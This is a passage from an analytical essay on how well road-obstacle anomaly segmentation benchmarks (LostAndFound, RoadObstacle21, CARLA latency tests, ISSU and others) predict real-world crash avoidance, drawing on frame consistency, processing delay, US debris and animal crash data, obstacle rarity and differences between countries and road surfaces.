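Correlated errors lead to more missed boxes in the first column but slightly fewer in the second, because scattered hits rarely form a run of three. With the same per-frame hit rate, a detector could therefore miss almost no boxes or more than half of them. False alarms also depend on correlation. A flicker that appears independently in 1% of frames would pass the three-frame rule in about one in a million sets of three consecutive frames, but a tar patch that looks like an obstacle in every frame would pass every time.

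### Consistency in real videos

*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) measures how stable detections are from frame to frame in recordings of real roads. It tests 11 existing methods and two of its own on LostAndFound, SOS (another German collection) and an Indian collection, and runs some of them on long videos from China. Some methods process single images and others use several frames together.

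Their consistency score looks at a run of frames and considers only the pixels that an obstacle covers in all of them. It gives the share of these pixels that the model flags in every frame. A model that flags the whole image would get a perfect result, so Rai and colleagues calculate the same share for the background and take the harmonic mean of the two:

VC* = 2 · VC(obstacle) · VC / (VC(obstacle) + VC)

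The table shows some of the results, in percent. CC-SAM2 is one of their own methods and builds on SAM 2, a general-purpose model for segmenting videos.

| Method | Input | AuPRC, LostAndFound | VC*, LostAndFound | AuPRC, SOS | VC*, SOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Single images | 6.2 | 0.0 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| Max Logit | Single images | 10.4 | 52.1 | 74.4 | 60.2 |
| RbA | Single images | 43.0 | 36.5 | 86.2 | 44.7 |
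| M2F-Video | Video | 60.5 | 35.1 | 57.2 | 43.1 |
| CC-SAM2 | Video | 57.8 | 54.2 | 79.2 | 43.3 |

The methods rank differently on the two scores. M2F-Video has the highest AuPRC on LostAndFound, but Max Logit is much more consistent with about a sixth of that AuPRC. On SOS, RbA has the highest AuPRC, but Max Logit is the most consistent. A high pixel-level AuPRC is therefore weak evidence of stable detection.

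VC* also has problems. Energy scores zero on all three of the smaller collections, even on SOS, where its AuPRC is respectable. This is probably because the threshold for turning scores into flagged pixels is unsuitable, not because its detections vanish in every run of frames. VC* also tracks fixed positions in the image, while a real obstacle moves and grows in the image as the vehicle approaches. If a small, distant obstacle shifts by more than its own width, no pixel belongs to it in all frames, so the calculation leaves it out.

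Consistency was very low on the Chinese videos, where the obstacles include traffic cones, poles and dustbins. CC-SAM2 reached a VC* of 8.3, and the next best method reached 1.9. CC-SAM2 also had the lowest FPR95 on all four collections. Rai and colleagues conclude from this that using several frames significantly reduces false positives, but CC-SAM2 also uses a different underlying model, so their results don't isolate the effect of using several frames. On LostAndFound, the two existing video methods had a higher FPR95 (27% and 58%) than the single-image method Mask2Anomaly (23%).

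CC-SAM2 did worse on SOS when it was given more frames at once, with its AuPRC falling from 65% with two frames to 17% with eight. Rai and colleagues suspect that the frames are too far apart, because SOS has labels on only every eighth frame of a 25-frames-per-second video. At 100 km/h, a car would travel 9 m between two labelled frames. It would therefore record only two or three of them over the 22 m in which it could still find the box in time, too few to test most of what the previous table describes.

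### Adding computing time to the score

The car keeps moving while the detector processes an image, which leaves less distance to stop. Chan and colleagues measured processing times on a workstation graphics card that ranged from 1.07 seconds per image for maximized entropy to 63.6 seconds for the slowest method. A car at 100 km/h travels 30 m in 1.07 seconds. If this time is added to the 0.5-second delay, the stopping distance grows from 78 m to 108 m, and the 30 cm box covers 31 pixels at that distance instead of 59. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, during which the car would travel 214 m. These times are for research software, and better engineering may reduce them. In 2016, Ramos and colleagues processed 22 images per second on a test vehicle.

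*Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that includes this delay. The researchers recorded 220 ten-second videos at 60 frames per second in seven towns of CARLA, an open driving simulator. Objects of 21 types appeared 10 to 50 m ahead of the moving vehicle. The researchers used 20 videos for evaluation and the other 200 to train the methods that needed training.

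An ordinary score compares the anomaly map for a frame with the correct labels for that frame. Tian and colleagues instead compare it with the labels for the frame that is current when the computation ends. The PEBAL method takes 587 milliseconds per frame, so its map is compared with the labels from 35 frames later. By then the obstacle has moved and grown in the image, and the map no longer matches it. The results below are for the original simulator images.

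| Method | Time per frame | AuPRC without delay | AuPRC with delay | FPR95 without delay | FPR95 with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 19 ms | 64.7% | 61.8% | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| DenseHybrid | 22 ms | 38.1% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 20.7% |
| SML | 33 ms | 67.4% | 63.8% | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| GMMSeg | 366 ms | 2.0% | 1.9% | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| PEBAL | 587 ms | 52.5% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 63.7% |

PEBAL has a lower FPR95 than SML when the delay is ignored, but a far higher one when it is counted. GMMSeg is slow, but its score barely changes because it hardly detects anything even without the delay.

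Tian and colleagues also used a neural network to redraw the same videos in the style of Cityscapes and of nuScenes, another collection of real street scenes. The reversal occurs again in the Cityscapes style. In the nuScenes style, PEBAL is worse than SML even before delay is counted, with an FPR95 of 32.7% against 16.0%. Changing the style also lowers SML's AuPRC from 67% to 38% (Cityscapes) and 26% (nuScenes), while SML's own delay lowers it by only two to four points in any style. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about real roads, but a slow method delivers outdated maps whatever the style.

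The latency-aware score measures how well an outline from an earlier video frame matches one from a later frame. Tian and colleagues claim too much when they say it measures whether a method "can truly prevent a car from crashing". The videos are recordings, so the detector's output never reaches a brake or a planner, and no vehicle stops or collides because of it.

An outline can fit badly and still be good enough for braking. At 50 km/h, a car moves 46 cm in 33 milliseconds. A box that was 10 m away grows in the image during that time, so its old outline covers at most 91% of its new area. To catch 95% of the new pixels, the threshold has to drop until it includes pixels that showed bare road when the camera took the picture. Even a perfect detector can therefore get a poor FPR95 on such a frame, although it has detected the box. This effect may also explain why DenseHybrid loses more than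 SML despite being faster, since a map with sharp edges gives low scores just outside the old outline.

The effect is weaker for distant obstacles, whose outlines change more slowly. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that near objects influence their score more and consider this realistic, because a driver should worry more about near objects. But distant obstacles usually matter more for the decision to brake, because the car can still stop for them.

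The software could also correct for much of the delay, because a vehicle that knows its own movement and the distance to an obstacle can calculate where the old outline should be now. Tian and colleagues do this in a separate consistency test, which projects each flagged region one second ahead and measures its overlap with the region flagged at that point. But a method can score well on this test without detecting anomalies accurately. GMMSeg reaches 84% consistency with an AuPRC of 2%, probably because it flags such large parts of the image that the regions overlap anyway.

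The stopping formula gives a rough estimate of how the delay affects crashes. At 50 km/h, with 0.5 seconds for everything other than computing the anomaly map, a car needs 23.5 m to stop with SML and 31.2 m with PEBAL. The car can stop in time with either method if an obstacle becomes detectable at 50 m, and with neither at 20 m. The difference in computing time affects whether the car hits the obstacle only if the obstacle first becomes detectable between 23.5 m and 31.2 m. If first detections were equally likely at every distance from 10 to 50 m, this would be about a fifth of encounters. That is a considerable share, but much smaller than one would expect from the jump in PEBAL's FPR95 from 7% to 64%.

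The benchmark scores a map for every frame, so it also leaves out the delay caused by skipped frames. A computer that needs 587 milliseconds per image and handles one image at a time would skip most frames. If an obstacle becomes detectable just after the computer has started on an image, the computer can't detect it until it processes the next one, so the car could travel up to another 8 m at 50 km/h before it reacts.

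## Staged obstacles and the rarity of real ones

The box in the calculations above was stationary, alone and in plain view on an empty road. Many obstacles in the test sets are like this because researchers placed them there. The argument's second premise is that such obstacles resemble the ones a vehicle meets in service.

### How the obstacles got into the pictures

For LostAndFound, Pinggera and colleagues chose objects they considered representative of what may lie on a road and varied their size and material. They excluded objects less than 5 cm high from the results because they considered these harmless. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset's typical surroundings as housing areas, parking lots and industrial areas.

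Chan and colleagues made RoadObstacle21 in a similar way. They took available objects that could reasonably appear on a street, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and placed them on the road. For RoadAnomaly21, they collected openly licensed photographs from the web that showed a street scene with at least one anomaly. The anomalies include elephants, aeroplanes, a tent and a piano. They call this a random sample of such photographs. Even if it is, it isn't a random sample of what drivers meet, because people are much more likely to photograph and upload an elephant on the road than a strip of tyre tread.

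Tian and colleagues explain that researchers stage obstacles because the alternative is dangerous and expensive. An object in a busy lane endangers drivers, and someone has to outline it by hand in every frame. Some researchers therefore work in uncrowded places, which Tian and colleagues consider unrepresentative of modern traffic.

The absence of traffic probably matters more than the odd choice of objects. On a busy motorway, the vehicle ahead can hide an obstacle until that vehicle swerves or drives over it. A car following two seconds behind at 100 km/h can then first detect the obstacle from about 56 m away. Under the assumptions used earlier, it needs 78 m to stop, so even with a perfect detector it could not avoid the obstacle by braking alone.

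Benchmark obstacles also differ from real ones in position and motion. In RoadObstacle21, road surrounds every obstacle, so a deer on the verge that is about to jump would be outside the evaluated area and would not count. Still photographs also can't show whether an object is rolling or falling, although LostAndFound includes some moving obstacles, such as a football. RoadAnomaly21 has more natural surroundings, but its anomalies can appear anywhere in the picture, even in the sky, so many were never in a vehicle's way.

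### What vehicles hit

The most detailed recent figures on debris crashes come from *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025), which estimates yearly averages for the United States from 2018 to 2023. Because national databases don't record whether a crash involved debris, the foundation's researchers read 901 Michigan police reports on crashes whose database codes suggested it. They then applied the share that did involve debris to the national counts of such crashes. They counted dead animals on the road as debris, but not live ones.

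| What happened | Crashes per year | Injuries per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object that fell from a vehicle, or that a vehicle set in motion, was part of the collision | 23,284 | 2,237 | 17 |
| A vehicle struck an object lying in the road | 24,239 | 1,852 | 20 |
| A driver avoided an object and then crashed | 5,764 | 1,378 | 35 |
| Total | 53,287 | 5,467 | 72 |

The staged test sets mostly imitate the type of crash in the second row, which accounts for 45% of the crashes and 28% of the deaths. In the type in the first row, there may be nothing on the road to detect until the last moment.

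Crashes after an avoidance manoeuvre make up 11% of the total but cause almost half of the deaths. These drivers had noticed the object, and most of them swerved. In the collision formula, such crashes contribute to c, the chance of a collision despite detection. A better detector would help only if it gave an earlier warning, and it would not determine how the vehicle responds.

The next table shows what the objects were in the 426 Michigan police reports in which the researchers confirmed debris. The reports are weighted to represent all such crashes.

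| Type of debris | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Vehicle parts, mostly tyres | 28.8% |
| Cargo, such as sofas, mattresses and kayaks | 18.7% |
| Tools and building materials, such as ladders and pallets | 8.8% |
| Natural debris, such as branches, dirt and dead animals | 7.7% |
| Road construction materials, such as concrete and gravel | 6.9% |
| Other, such as a "large piece of metal" | 8.5% |
| Unknown | 20.6% |

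Tyres alone appear in 68 of the 426 reports. Of the three examples that Chan and colleagues give for RoadObstacle21, only the tree stump has an obvious counterpart in the table. But a sleigh may test much the same ability as a ladder, since a detector for unfamiliar objects isn't supposed to rely on knowing what they are. The difference in object types is therefore a weaker objection than it seems.

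Fallen trees are a harder case because, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* points out, they belong to a known class, vegetation, and are unusual only in where they lie. SAFe gives vegetation the minimum anomaly score, so it will probably suppress a real obstacle if its segmentation model labels a fallen branch as vegetation.

An earlier study by the same foundation, Tefft's *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (2016), found that 33% of debris crashes occurred on Interstate highways, against 8% of other crashes. The quiet streets and parking lots in LostAndFound are a poor match for this. Weather is less of a problem, because about 85% of debris crashes happened without rain, snow or fog, about the same share as for other crashes.

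Tefft estimated 50,658 crashes, 9,805 injuries and 125 deaths a year. The later figures for injuries and deaths are much lower, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety warns against comparing the two sets of results, and the difference doesn't show that roads became safer. Tefft had only 132 detailed reports, too few to treat severe crashes separately. With 901 reports, the foundation found that among crashes with suspicious codes, severe ones were less likely to involve debris than minor ones.

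Official figures are higher still. *Highway Safety* (2012), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, cites data from the road safety agency NHTSA showing about 440 deaths from roadway debris in 2010. Carey's *AAA Reminds Drivers to Beware of Road Debris* cites NHTSA figures of 895 deaths and 17,203 injuries from debris and unsecured loads in 2022.

Part of the gap probably comes from relying on database codes. Before the foundation's researchers adjusted for what they found in the crash reports, their own selection contained 1,539 deaths over six years, or more than 250 a year. In Michigan, only 13 of the 44 fatal crashes they reviewed involved debris. But NHTSA's figure of 895 is also far above 250, so it must cover other kinds of crash. The lower estimate is better supported because people read the reports, though it assumes that Michigan's share holds for the whole country.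 The foundation acknowledges that the true number could be higher.

### Animals

Vehicles hit live animals much more often than debris. The insurer State Farm estimated that there were over 1.8 million animal collision claims in the United States from July 2023 to June 2024, according to CollisionWeek's *State Farm Data Shows Odds of Hitting an Animal Down Slightly* (2024). Nearly 1.3 million involved deer, followed by rodents, dogs, raccoons and coyotes. Karmactive's *1.7M Animal Collisions* reports a State Farm estimate of 1.7 million for the next twelve months.

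Insurance claims and police reports aren't comparable, but Michigan has police figures for both kinds of crash. Michigan Traffic Crash Facts, the state's crash statistics service, lists 58,324 vehicle-deer crashes in 2024. The debris study implies about 2,900 debris crashes a year there, so deer crashes are about 20 times as common.

Most collisions with animals only damage the vehicle. In Michigan, this was true of 97% of collisions with deer, while 14 were fatal. Nationally, 164 people died in collisions with animals in 2021, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2024), which adds that fatal cases often involve a second impact, for instance with a tree or another vehicle. Many of the dead are probably motorcyclists. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation counted seven deaths in 221 motorcycle crashes with deer in 2024 and two in 17,376 passenger vehicle crashes with deer. For automated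 cars, animals are therefore a common cause of damage but a rare cause of death.

A deer is an anomaly by the usual definition because Cityscapes has no class for it. It's also a moving obstacle that often enters from outside the road, typically around dawn or dusk. The photographs in RoadAnomaly21 show real animals, but Bogdoll and colleagues note that all the photographs were taken in daylight.

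### What crash records leave out

Crash records don't include encounters that ended without a crash. If a driver sees a ladder, changes lanes and drives on, nobody files a report. The police don't hear of every collision either, and Claims Journal (2016) points out that there are probably many more debris crashes than are reported.

The encounter rate λ therefore remains unknown. If Americans drive about 5 trillion km a year, they have one reported debris crash per 94 million km. That rate is consistent with meeting an obstacle every 10,000 km and crashing in one of 9,400 encounters, or with meeting one every million km and crashing in one of 94. But an automated vehicle that hits 5% of the obstacles it meets would have a collision every 200,000 km in the first case and every 20 million km in the second.

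The records also over-represent objects that human drivers notice too late or react to badly, and a camera may fail on different ones. A brown sofa on a dark road is hard for a person to see, but a detector could also miss a white mattress in bright sunlight if it mistakes the mattress for a road marking. Recordings from ordinary cars could fill part of the gap, since they show near misses and uneventful encounters as well as crashes. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety mentions one such study but notes that it covers both debris and roadside objects.

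Even so, the figures bear on the fourth premise, that such obstacles cause enough crashes to reveal a difference between detectors. Tefft estimated 501 deaths in debris-related crashes over four years. US roads had 121,065 fatal crashes in that period, so debris played a part in about 0.4% of them. Telling the invented detectors A and B apart took about 135 million km of driving with each. Reported debris crashes are about 75 times rarer than the collisions in that example, so the company would need about 10 billion km with each detector if one again led to a quarter fewer crashes than the other.

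Animal strikes are easier to study because they are more common. HLDI, a US institute that analyses insurance losses, found 13 animal-strike claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years in November, the peak month, in both 2020 and 2023. If each vehicle drives 20,000 km a year, this is about one claim per 1.5 million km, close to the rates for the invented detectors.

### Precision when obstacles are rare

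Every image in RoadObstacle21 contains an obstacle, whereas a vehicle can drive for hours without meeting one. This matters because precision depends on how many obstacle pixels there are to find. If P is the share of pixels that show obstacles, N the share that show free road, R the recall and F the share of free-road pixels wrongly flagged, then

precision = R · P / (R · P + F · N)

In RoadObstacle21, obstacles cover 0.12% of all pixels and free road covers 39.08%. The rest lies outside the evaluated area. The best FPR95 in the results of 2021 was 0.8%, for maximized entropy. At 95% recall, this gives

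0.95 × 0.12 / (0.95 × 0.12 + 0.008 × 39.08) ≈ 27%

About one flagged pixel in four belongs to an obstacle. If obstacle pixels were a thousand times rarer and everything else stayed the same, about one flagged pixel in 2,800 would belong to an obstacle, a precision of about 0.04%.

Assuming that obstacles are a thousand times rarer than in the test set still overstates how common they are. If an obstacle is in view for the last 100 m before the vehicle reaches it, an obstacle in one of every 1,000 images corresponds to one encounter per 100 km, which is more than most drivers would recognise from experience. The invented example used ten encounters per million km, or one per 100,000 km, which makes obstacles a million times rarer than in the test set. The table also includes SAFe, whose FPR95 of 0.04% is twenty times lower.

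| Obstacle pixels | Encounters | Precision, maximized entropy | Precision, SAFe |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in RoadObstacle21 | Obstacle in every image | 27% | 88% |
| 1,000 times rarer | One per 100 km | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 times rarer | One per 100,000 km | 0.00004% | 0.0007% |

In the first row, SAFe appears to have nearly solved the task. In the second, more than 99% of the pixels it flags are false positives. As obstacles become rarer, AuPRC falls along with precision, but FPR95 stays the same. FPR95 is therefore safer to carry over to real roads, though a reader who sees 0.04% may not realise how much road that rate applies to.

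Repeating the calculation for whole regions instead of pixels gives a closer estimate of the alarms a vehicle would raise. At the default threshold and an overlap limit of 50%, maximized entropy found 211 obstacles in the 327 test images and produced 158 false regions. At the same rates, if only one image in 1,000 contained an obstacle, 211 real detections would come with about 158,000 false regions. At ten images per second, that is nearly five false regions per second, although many would be repeat detections of the same patch.

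These figures assume that the detector makes as many errors on empty roads as on the test images. It could make fewer, because some of the false regions on the test images may have covered an obstacle but spilled too far onto the road around it, which can't happen where there is no obstacle. It could also make more, because thousands of kilometres of ordinary road contain many more puddles, manhole covers and tar patches than the eight scenes of RoadObstacle21. Measuring the actual error rate would require recordings of ordinary driving.

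### Choosing a threshold without the answers

The rarity of obstacles also affects the choice of threshold. The benchmark's default threshold is the one that gives the highest pixel-level F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the test images, and finding it requires labels that no deployed system has. Chan and colleagues encourage research groups to submit their own flagged regions instead, partly because the default threshold was a poor choice for some methods' component scores.

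The best threshold for the test set can be wrong for real roads even if the detector performs identically on both. For example, a lenient threshold might catch 90% of obstacle pixels and wrongly flag 0.05% of the free road, while a strict one catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.01%.

| Obstacle pixels | F1, lenient threshold | F1, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As in RoadObstacle21 | 87% | 81% |
| 1,000 times rarer | 1.1% | 4.1% |

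The default procedure would choose the lenient threshold, although the strict one has almost four times the F1 when obstacles are rare. But with the strict threshold, the detector misses three times as many obstacle pixels. So the published score would come from the lenient threshold, while a vehicle might have to use the strict one and have lower recall than that score suggests.

F1 isn't the right basis for choosing the threshold anyway, since it ignores how much worse a collision is than an unnecessary alarm. Engineers could instead decide how many false alarms per 100 km they can accept, then use recordings of ordinary roads without obstacles to set the threshold accordingly. Such recordings are cheap and need almost no labelling. Engineers would then use the staged obstacles only to measure how many the detector finds at that threshold. This would answer most of the prevalence objection,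 though how well it did so would depend on what the vehicle does with each alarm.

### Obstacles found in ordinary driving

Researchers can also search existing recordings for obstacles instead of staging them. CODA, a group of data sets from 2022, is the main example in the survey by Bogdoll and colleagues. One part comes from ONCE, a collection of driving recordings with camera and lidar. Software grouped the lidar points into objects, located these objects in the camera images and discarded those that an ordinary object detector could classify. People then removed false finds and added objects the software had missed. This produced 1,057 images with 32 types of unusual object.

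For the parts based on two older collections, KITTI and nuScenes, the researchers went through objects with uncommon labels, such as "misc". These parts have only 309 and 134 images. A later, larger part has 4,167 images from SODA10M, a crowdsourced collection without lidar. For this part, a model trained on images and text suggested labels, which people reviewed.

These objects have natural positions and traffic around them, but the search introduces its own bias. It misses objects too flat to form a group of lidar points. The filter also discards an unfamiliar object if the detector confidently mistakes it for a car, which is the sort of error anomaly segmentation should catch. The manual additions may restore some of the missing objects.

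In most parts of CODA, the unusual objects are at the side of the road, away from the vehicle's path, though the SODA10M part has more of them in the middle of the image. Real obstacles in the lane are so rare that a search of unstaged footage would probably find mostly roadside objects, but this leaves few examples of the situation that matters most for crashes. CODA also marks objects with boxes instead of outlines, so researchers can't compute AuPRC or FPR95 on it in the usual way or directly compare how methods rank on it and on RoadObstacle21.

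Two other collections avoid searching for rare objects by treating ordinary ones as unknown. BDD-Anomaly removes all images with motorcycles, trains or bicycles from the training data of a US driving collection and uses 810 of them as a test set. Vistas-NP treats people as the anomaly and has 11,167 test images. Everything in these images is where it would normally be. However, every real driving system already recognises these "anomalies", so the results don't show how well a detector finds a tyre or a pallet.

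Mining also leaves the prevalence problem unsolved, because a collection that keeps only images with something unusual in them excludes images of empty road, where most false alarms would occur.

### Comparing methods on staged data

A benchmark that doesn't resemble the road can still be defended as fair, because every method gets the same stuffed toy in the same place and the better method should still score higher. Staging also lets researchers put one object at several distances or on several surfaces and see what changes. Failures are informative too, since a detector that misses a crate in plain view on an empty road is unlikely to do better in dense traffic.

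Chan and colleagues ran the same methods on several collections, so their first results allow a partial test of this reply. The table gives AuPRC in percent for seven of the methods. Road inpainting repaints patches of road and compares the result with the photograph, so it applies only to obstacles on the road.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 (web) | RoadObstacle21 (staged) | LostAndFound-NoKnown (staged) |
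|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 70.3 | 81.8 |
| Road inpainting | – | 52.6 | 83.0 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 37.2 | 57.1 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 0.8 | 61.7 |
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 15.7 | 30.1 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Methods rank fairly similarly on the web photographs and the staged obstacles of RoadObstacle21. Of the ten methods tested on both, the same three lead in the same order. The rank correlation over all ten is 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Between RoadObstacle21 and the other staged collection, LostAndFound-NoKnown, it is 0.67 over eleven methods. But the three leaders on RoadObstacle21 appear in reverse order on LostAndFound-NoKnown, and embedding density moves from last place to fourth. Chan and colleagues attribute its poor result on RoadObstacle21 to road surfaces that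 differ from those in Cityscapes.

So the reply is right about large differences in quality, at least for these early methods. An ensemble of ordinary segmentation networks, for example, does badly everywhere. The reply is much weaker for choosing between good methods. Maximized entropy led road inpainting by more than 32 points on one set of staged obstacles and trailed it by 5 on another, while the five best methods on RoadObstacle21 today are within 4 points of each other.

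## Other countries, roads and cameras

Maximized entropy and road inpainting swap ranks between two sets of staged obstacles, which come from Germany and Switzerland. If rankings change that much between neighbouring countries, they may change more on an Indian street or in a snowstorm.

### How European the test images are

In the main test sets, only the 100 test photographs of RoadAnomaly21 can show a street outside Europe. The Fishyscapes sets reuse European images from LostAndFound and Cityscapes, and Chan and colleagues, who created RoadObstacle21, call it "highly biased to European context", in its objects as well as its streets.

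The training images tilt the evidence further towards Europe. Most detectors learn what is normal from Cityscapes, which shows European streets in good weather. LostAndFound has the same recording setup, so a detector trained on Cityscapes and tested on LostAndFound is tested with much the same camera and on the same kind of street.

LostAndFound and the images Fishyscapes selected from it show only clear weather. RoadObstacle21 adds snow and wet roads, but its main score seems to exclude night scenes. Its seven daytime settings account for all 327 images, so the night images must be among the 85 that Chan and colleagues left out because of domain shift, a change in how images look between training and use. The American BDD-Anomaly covers night, rain and snow, but contains no truly unfamiliar objects.

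### Rankings from one data set to another

Chan and colleagues ran the same methods on one set of anomalies from Germany and one from around the world. Newer methods have outperformed all of these, but the 2021 results show how well scores carry over from one set to the other. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a pixel's internal features lie from those typical of the nearest known class.

| Method | AuPRC, RoadAnomaly21 (worldwide) | AuPRC, Fishyscapes Lost & Found (Germany) | FPR95, RoadAnomaly21 | FPR95, Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
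|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 85.5% | 44.3% | 15.0% | 37.7% |
| SynBoost | 56.4% | 64.9% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3% | 5.1% | 25.9% | 29.8% |
| Embedding density | 37.5% | 8.9% | 70.8% | 42.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0% | 32.9% | 87.0% | 8.7% |

The AuPRC columns exaggerate the difference, because anomalies cover about 14% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.2% in the German set. This does not affect FPR95, which still changes a great deal. Mahalanobis distance has the lowest FPR95 of the ten methods on the German images and the second highest on the worldwide ones. Chan and colleagues attribute its good result on the German images to their similarity to Cityscapes.

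Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between the two AuPRC columns is 0.44. The two sets rank 17 of the 45 pairs of methods in opposite order, so picking the better of two methods on one set would mean picking the worse one for the other set 38% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With only ten methods, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in five. Component F1 gives a similar correlation, 0.38, so the way AuPRC counts pixels is not the main cause of the disagreement between the sets.

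But these sets differ in object size as well as country. The average anomaly covers 4.1% of the image in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.13% in the German set, so a method that is good at detecting large objects would also do worse on the German set.

The two obstacle sets make a cleaner comparison, since obstacles cover 0.12% of all pixels in both. The methods' rankings on the two sets have a correlation of 0.67, and 13 of 55 pairs of methods swap places. Embedding density is in seven of those 13 pairs, and without it the correlation rises to 0.90. So for most of the early methods, the ranking changes little between LostAndFound's German streets and the other German and Swiss streets in RoadObstacle21. But embedding density's fairly high score on LostAndFound did not predict its score of only 0.8% on RoadObstacle21.

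### Differences between road surfaces

Chan and colleagues also scored each setting in RoadObstacle21 separately. The table shows AuPRC in percent. The last two rows cover the images that they left out of the main score.

| Setting | Images | Maximized entropy | SynBoost | Road inpainting | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel road | 33 | 98.6 | 84.7 | 88.4 | 65.8 |
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 | 96.9 | 89.3 | 77.0 | 46.7 |
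| Grey asphalt in village and forest | 66 | 94.8 | 81.2 | 93.5 | 84.7 |
| Brick road | 39 | 93.9 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 83.6 |
| Cracked road surrounded by snow | 40 | 77.1 | 46.1 | 21.0 | 25.9 |
| Motorway | 30 | 64.3 | 53.8 | 83.1 | 61.2 |
| Sun reflecting off a wet road | 72 | 43.2 | 43.1 | 29.4 | 13.9 |
| All of the above | 327 | 85.1 | 70.3 | 52.6 | 20.9 |
| Night | part of the 85 | 41.0 | 14.5 | 51.2 | 14.2 |
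| Snowstorm | part of the 85 | 30.5 | 46.4 | 55.3 | 21.2 |

Maximized entropy comes first in the overall comparison by a wide margin, but road inpainting scores higher on the motorway, at night and in the snowstorm. On the motorway, maximized entropy has a component F1 of 35.1%, against 78.1% for road inpainting. A third of debris crashes in the United States happen on Interstate highways, while motorway images make up 9% of this test. An engineer who chose a motorway detector by the main score would pick the worse of the two, though this conclusion rests on only 30 images.

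Mahalanobis distance has an average AuPRC of 52% over the seven settings, weighted by number of images, but only 21% overall, because the overall AuPRC applies each threshold to all images at once. If glare on a wet road gets higher anomaly scores than a real obstacle on grey asphalt, no single threshold can separate obstacles from road in both places. The overall figure is harsh but realistic, because a vehicle drives from one surface to the next and would have to recognise the change before it could adjust the threshold.

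### Why unfamiliar roads cause false alarms

A detector that flags whatever was rare in its training images can flag a crate, but also gravel, snow or the colours of a different camera. Embedding density, which estimates how common a pixel's features are in Cityscapes, is an extreme case. At the default threshold and an overlap limit of 50%, it produced about two false regions per image on LostAndFound and 34 on RoadObstacle21. It missed 56% of the obstacles on LostAndFound and 63% on RoadObstacle21, so its AuPRC collapsed mainly because of false alarms. These still matter for crash risk, because a stricter threshold to reduce them would make the detector miss more obstacles.

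*ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) demonstrated the problem by adding smog to street images. PEBAL, then a leading detector, did much worse on the smoggy versions. The paper explains that such detectors typically can't tell a change in viewing conditions from a new kind of object, so they give high anomaly scores to ordinary pixels as well.

Their remedy adapts the network to each image while it is in use. Many networks rescale their internal features with averages from the training images. Gao and colleagues first measure how far the image's own averages are from these and turn the distance into a probability p that the conditions are unfamiliar. They then use the mixture

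μ = p · μ(image) + (1 − p) · μ(training)

and mix the variances in the same way. Smog changes the features across the whole image, whereas a small crate hardly affects the average, so this step can correct for smog without making the crate look normal.

In a second step, the network trains briefly on its own predictions for the image. The usual method makes all predictions more confident, which can lower the crate's anomaly score. Gao and colleagues therefore fit two bell curves to the image's anomaly scores and treat pixels under the higher curve as probable anomalies. They report improvements for several detectors, especially under strong domain shift. On an empty road, however, the second step could treat ordinary pixels as probable anomalies, because the higher curve would have no others to fit.

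### Tests on Indian roads

The early methods did very badly on a 2020 Indian dataset of small obstacles. SynBoost, the best of them, had an AuPRC of 12.5% and missed 1,009 of 1,203 obstacles even at an overlap threshold of 25%. But these results are weak evidence about India because, as Chan and colleagues point out, the dataset's creators wanted to show the value of lidar and deliberately included dark, blurry images with barely visible obstacles.

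ISSU, the 2025 benchmark on which SAFe scored well on the road but poorly over the whole scene, is a much better test. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues built it from recordings of Indian traffic and describe it in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*. The team includes researchers from IIIT Hyderabad, Prague and Zagreb. They labelled anomalies on the road or within two metres of it, such as tyres, animals, piles of sand and deep potholes, amid traffic and roadside stalls. They excluded auto-rickshaws from scoring because these are common in India, although a rickshaw counts as an anomaly in RoadAnomaly21.

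ISSU has 3,436 training images without anomalies, 980 still test images and 1,140 labelled frames from videos. The stills come from the same sources as the training images, while the videos come from a consumer dashcam with lower image quality. Laskar and colleagues trained each method once on the Indian images and once on Cityscapes, then tested both versions. They also used outlier exposure to train UNO and RbA. The table gives AuPRC for obstacles on the road, with FPR95 in brackets.

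| Method | Stills, Indian training | Stills, Cityscapes training | Dashcam, Indian training | Dashcam, Cityscapes training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 94.0% (1.2%) | 66.3% (90.8%) | 56.1% (92.3%) | 49.1% (90.5%) |
| RbA | 95.8% (1.7%) | 76.1% (68.9%) | 57.2% (33.7%) | 37.9% (87.9%) |
| PixOOD | 93.1% (4.3%) | 92.3% (5.1%) | 83.1% (10.1%) | 84.3% (10.8%) |

UNO and RbA both have an FPR95 below 0.2% on RoadObstacle21, but when trained on Cityscapes they have to flag most of the Indian road to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. The published RoadObstacle21 scores may come from differently trained versions, but the first two columns don't have that problem. Both methods do well on the Indian stills after training on Indian data, so the obstacles aren't too hard to find.

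However, training on Cityscapes changes the streets, the camera and the definition of road at once. Laskar and colleagues label drivable ground beside the road as road, but a Cityscapes model may have learned to classify a strip of dirt there as terrain.

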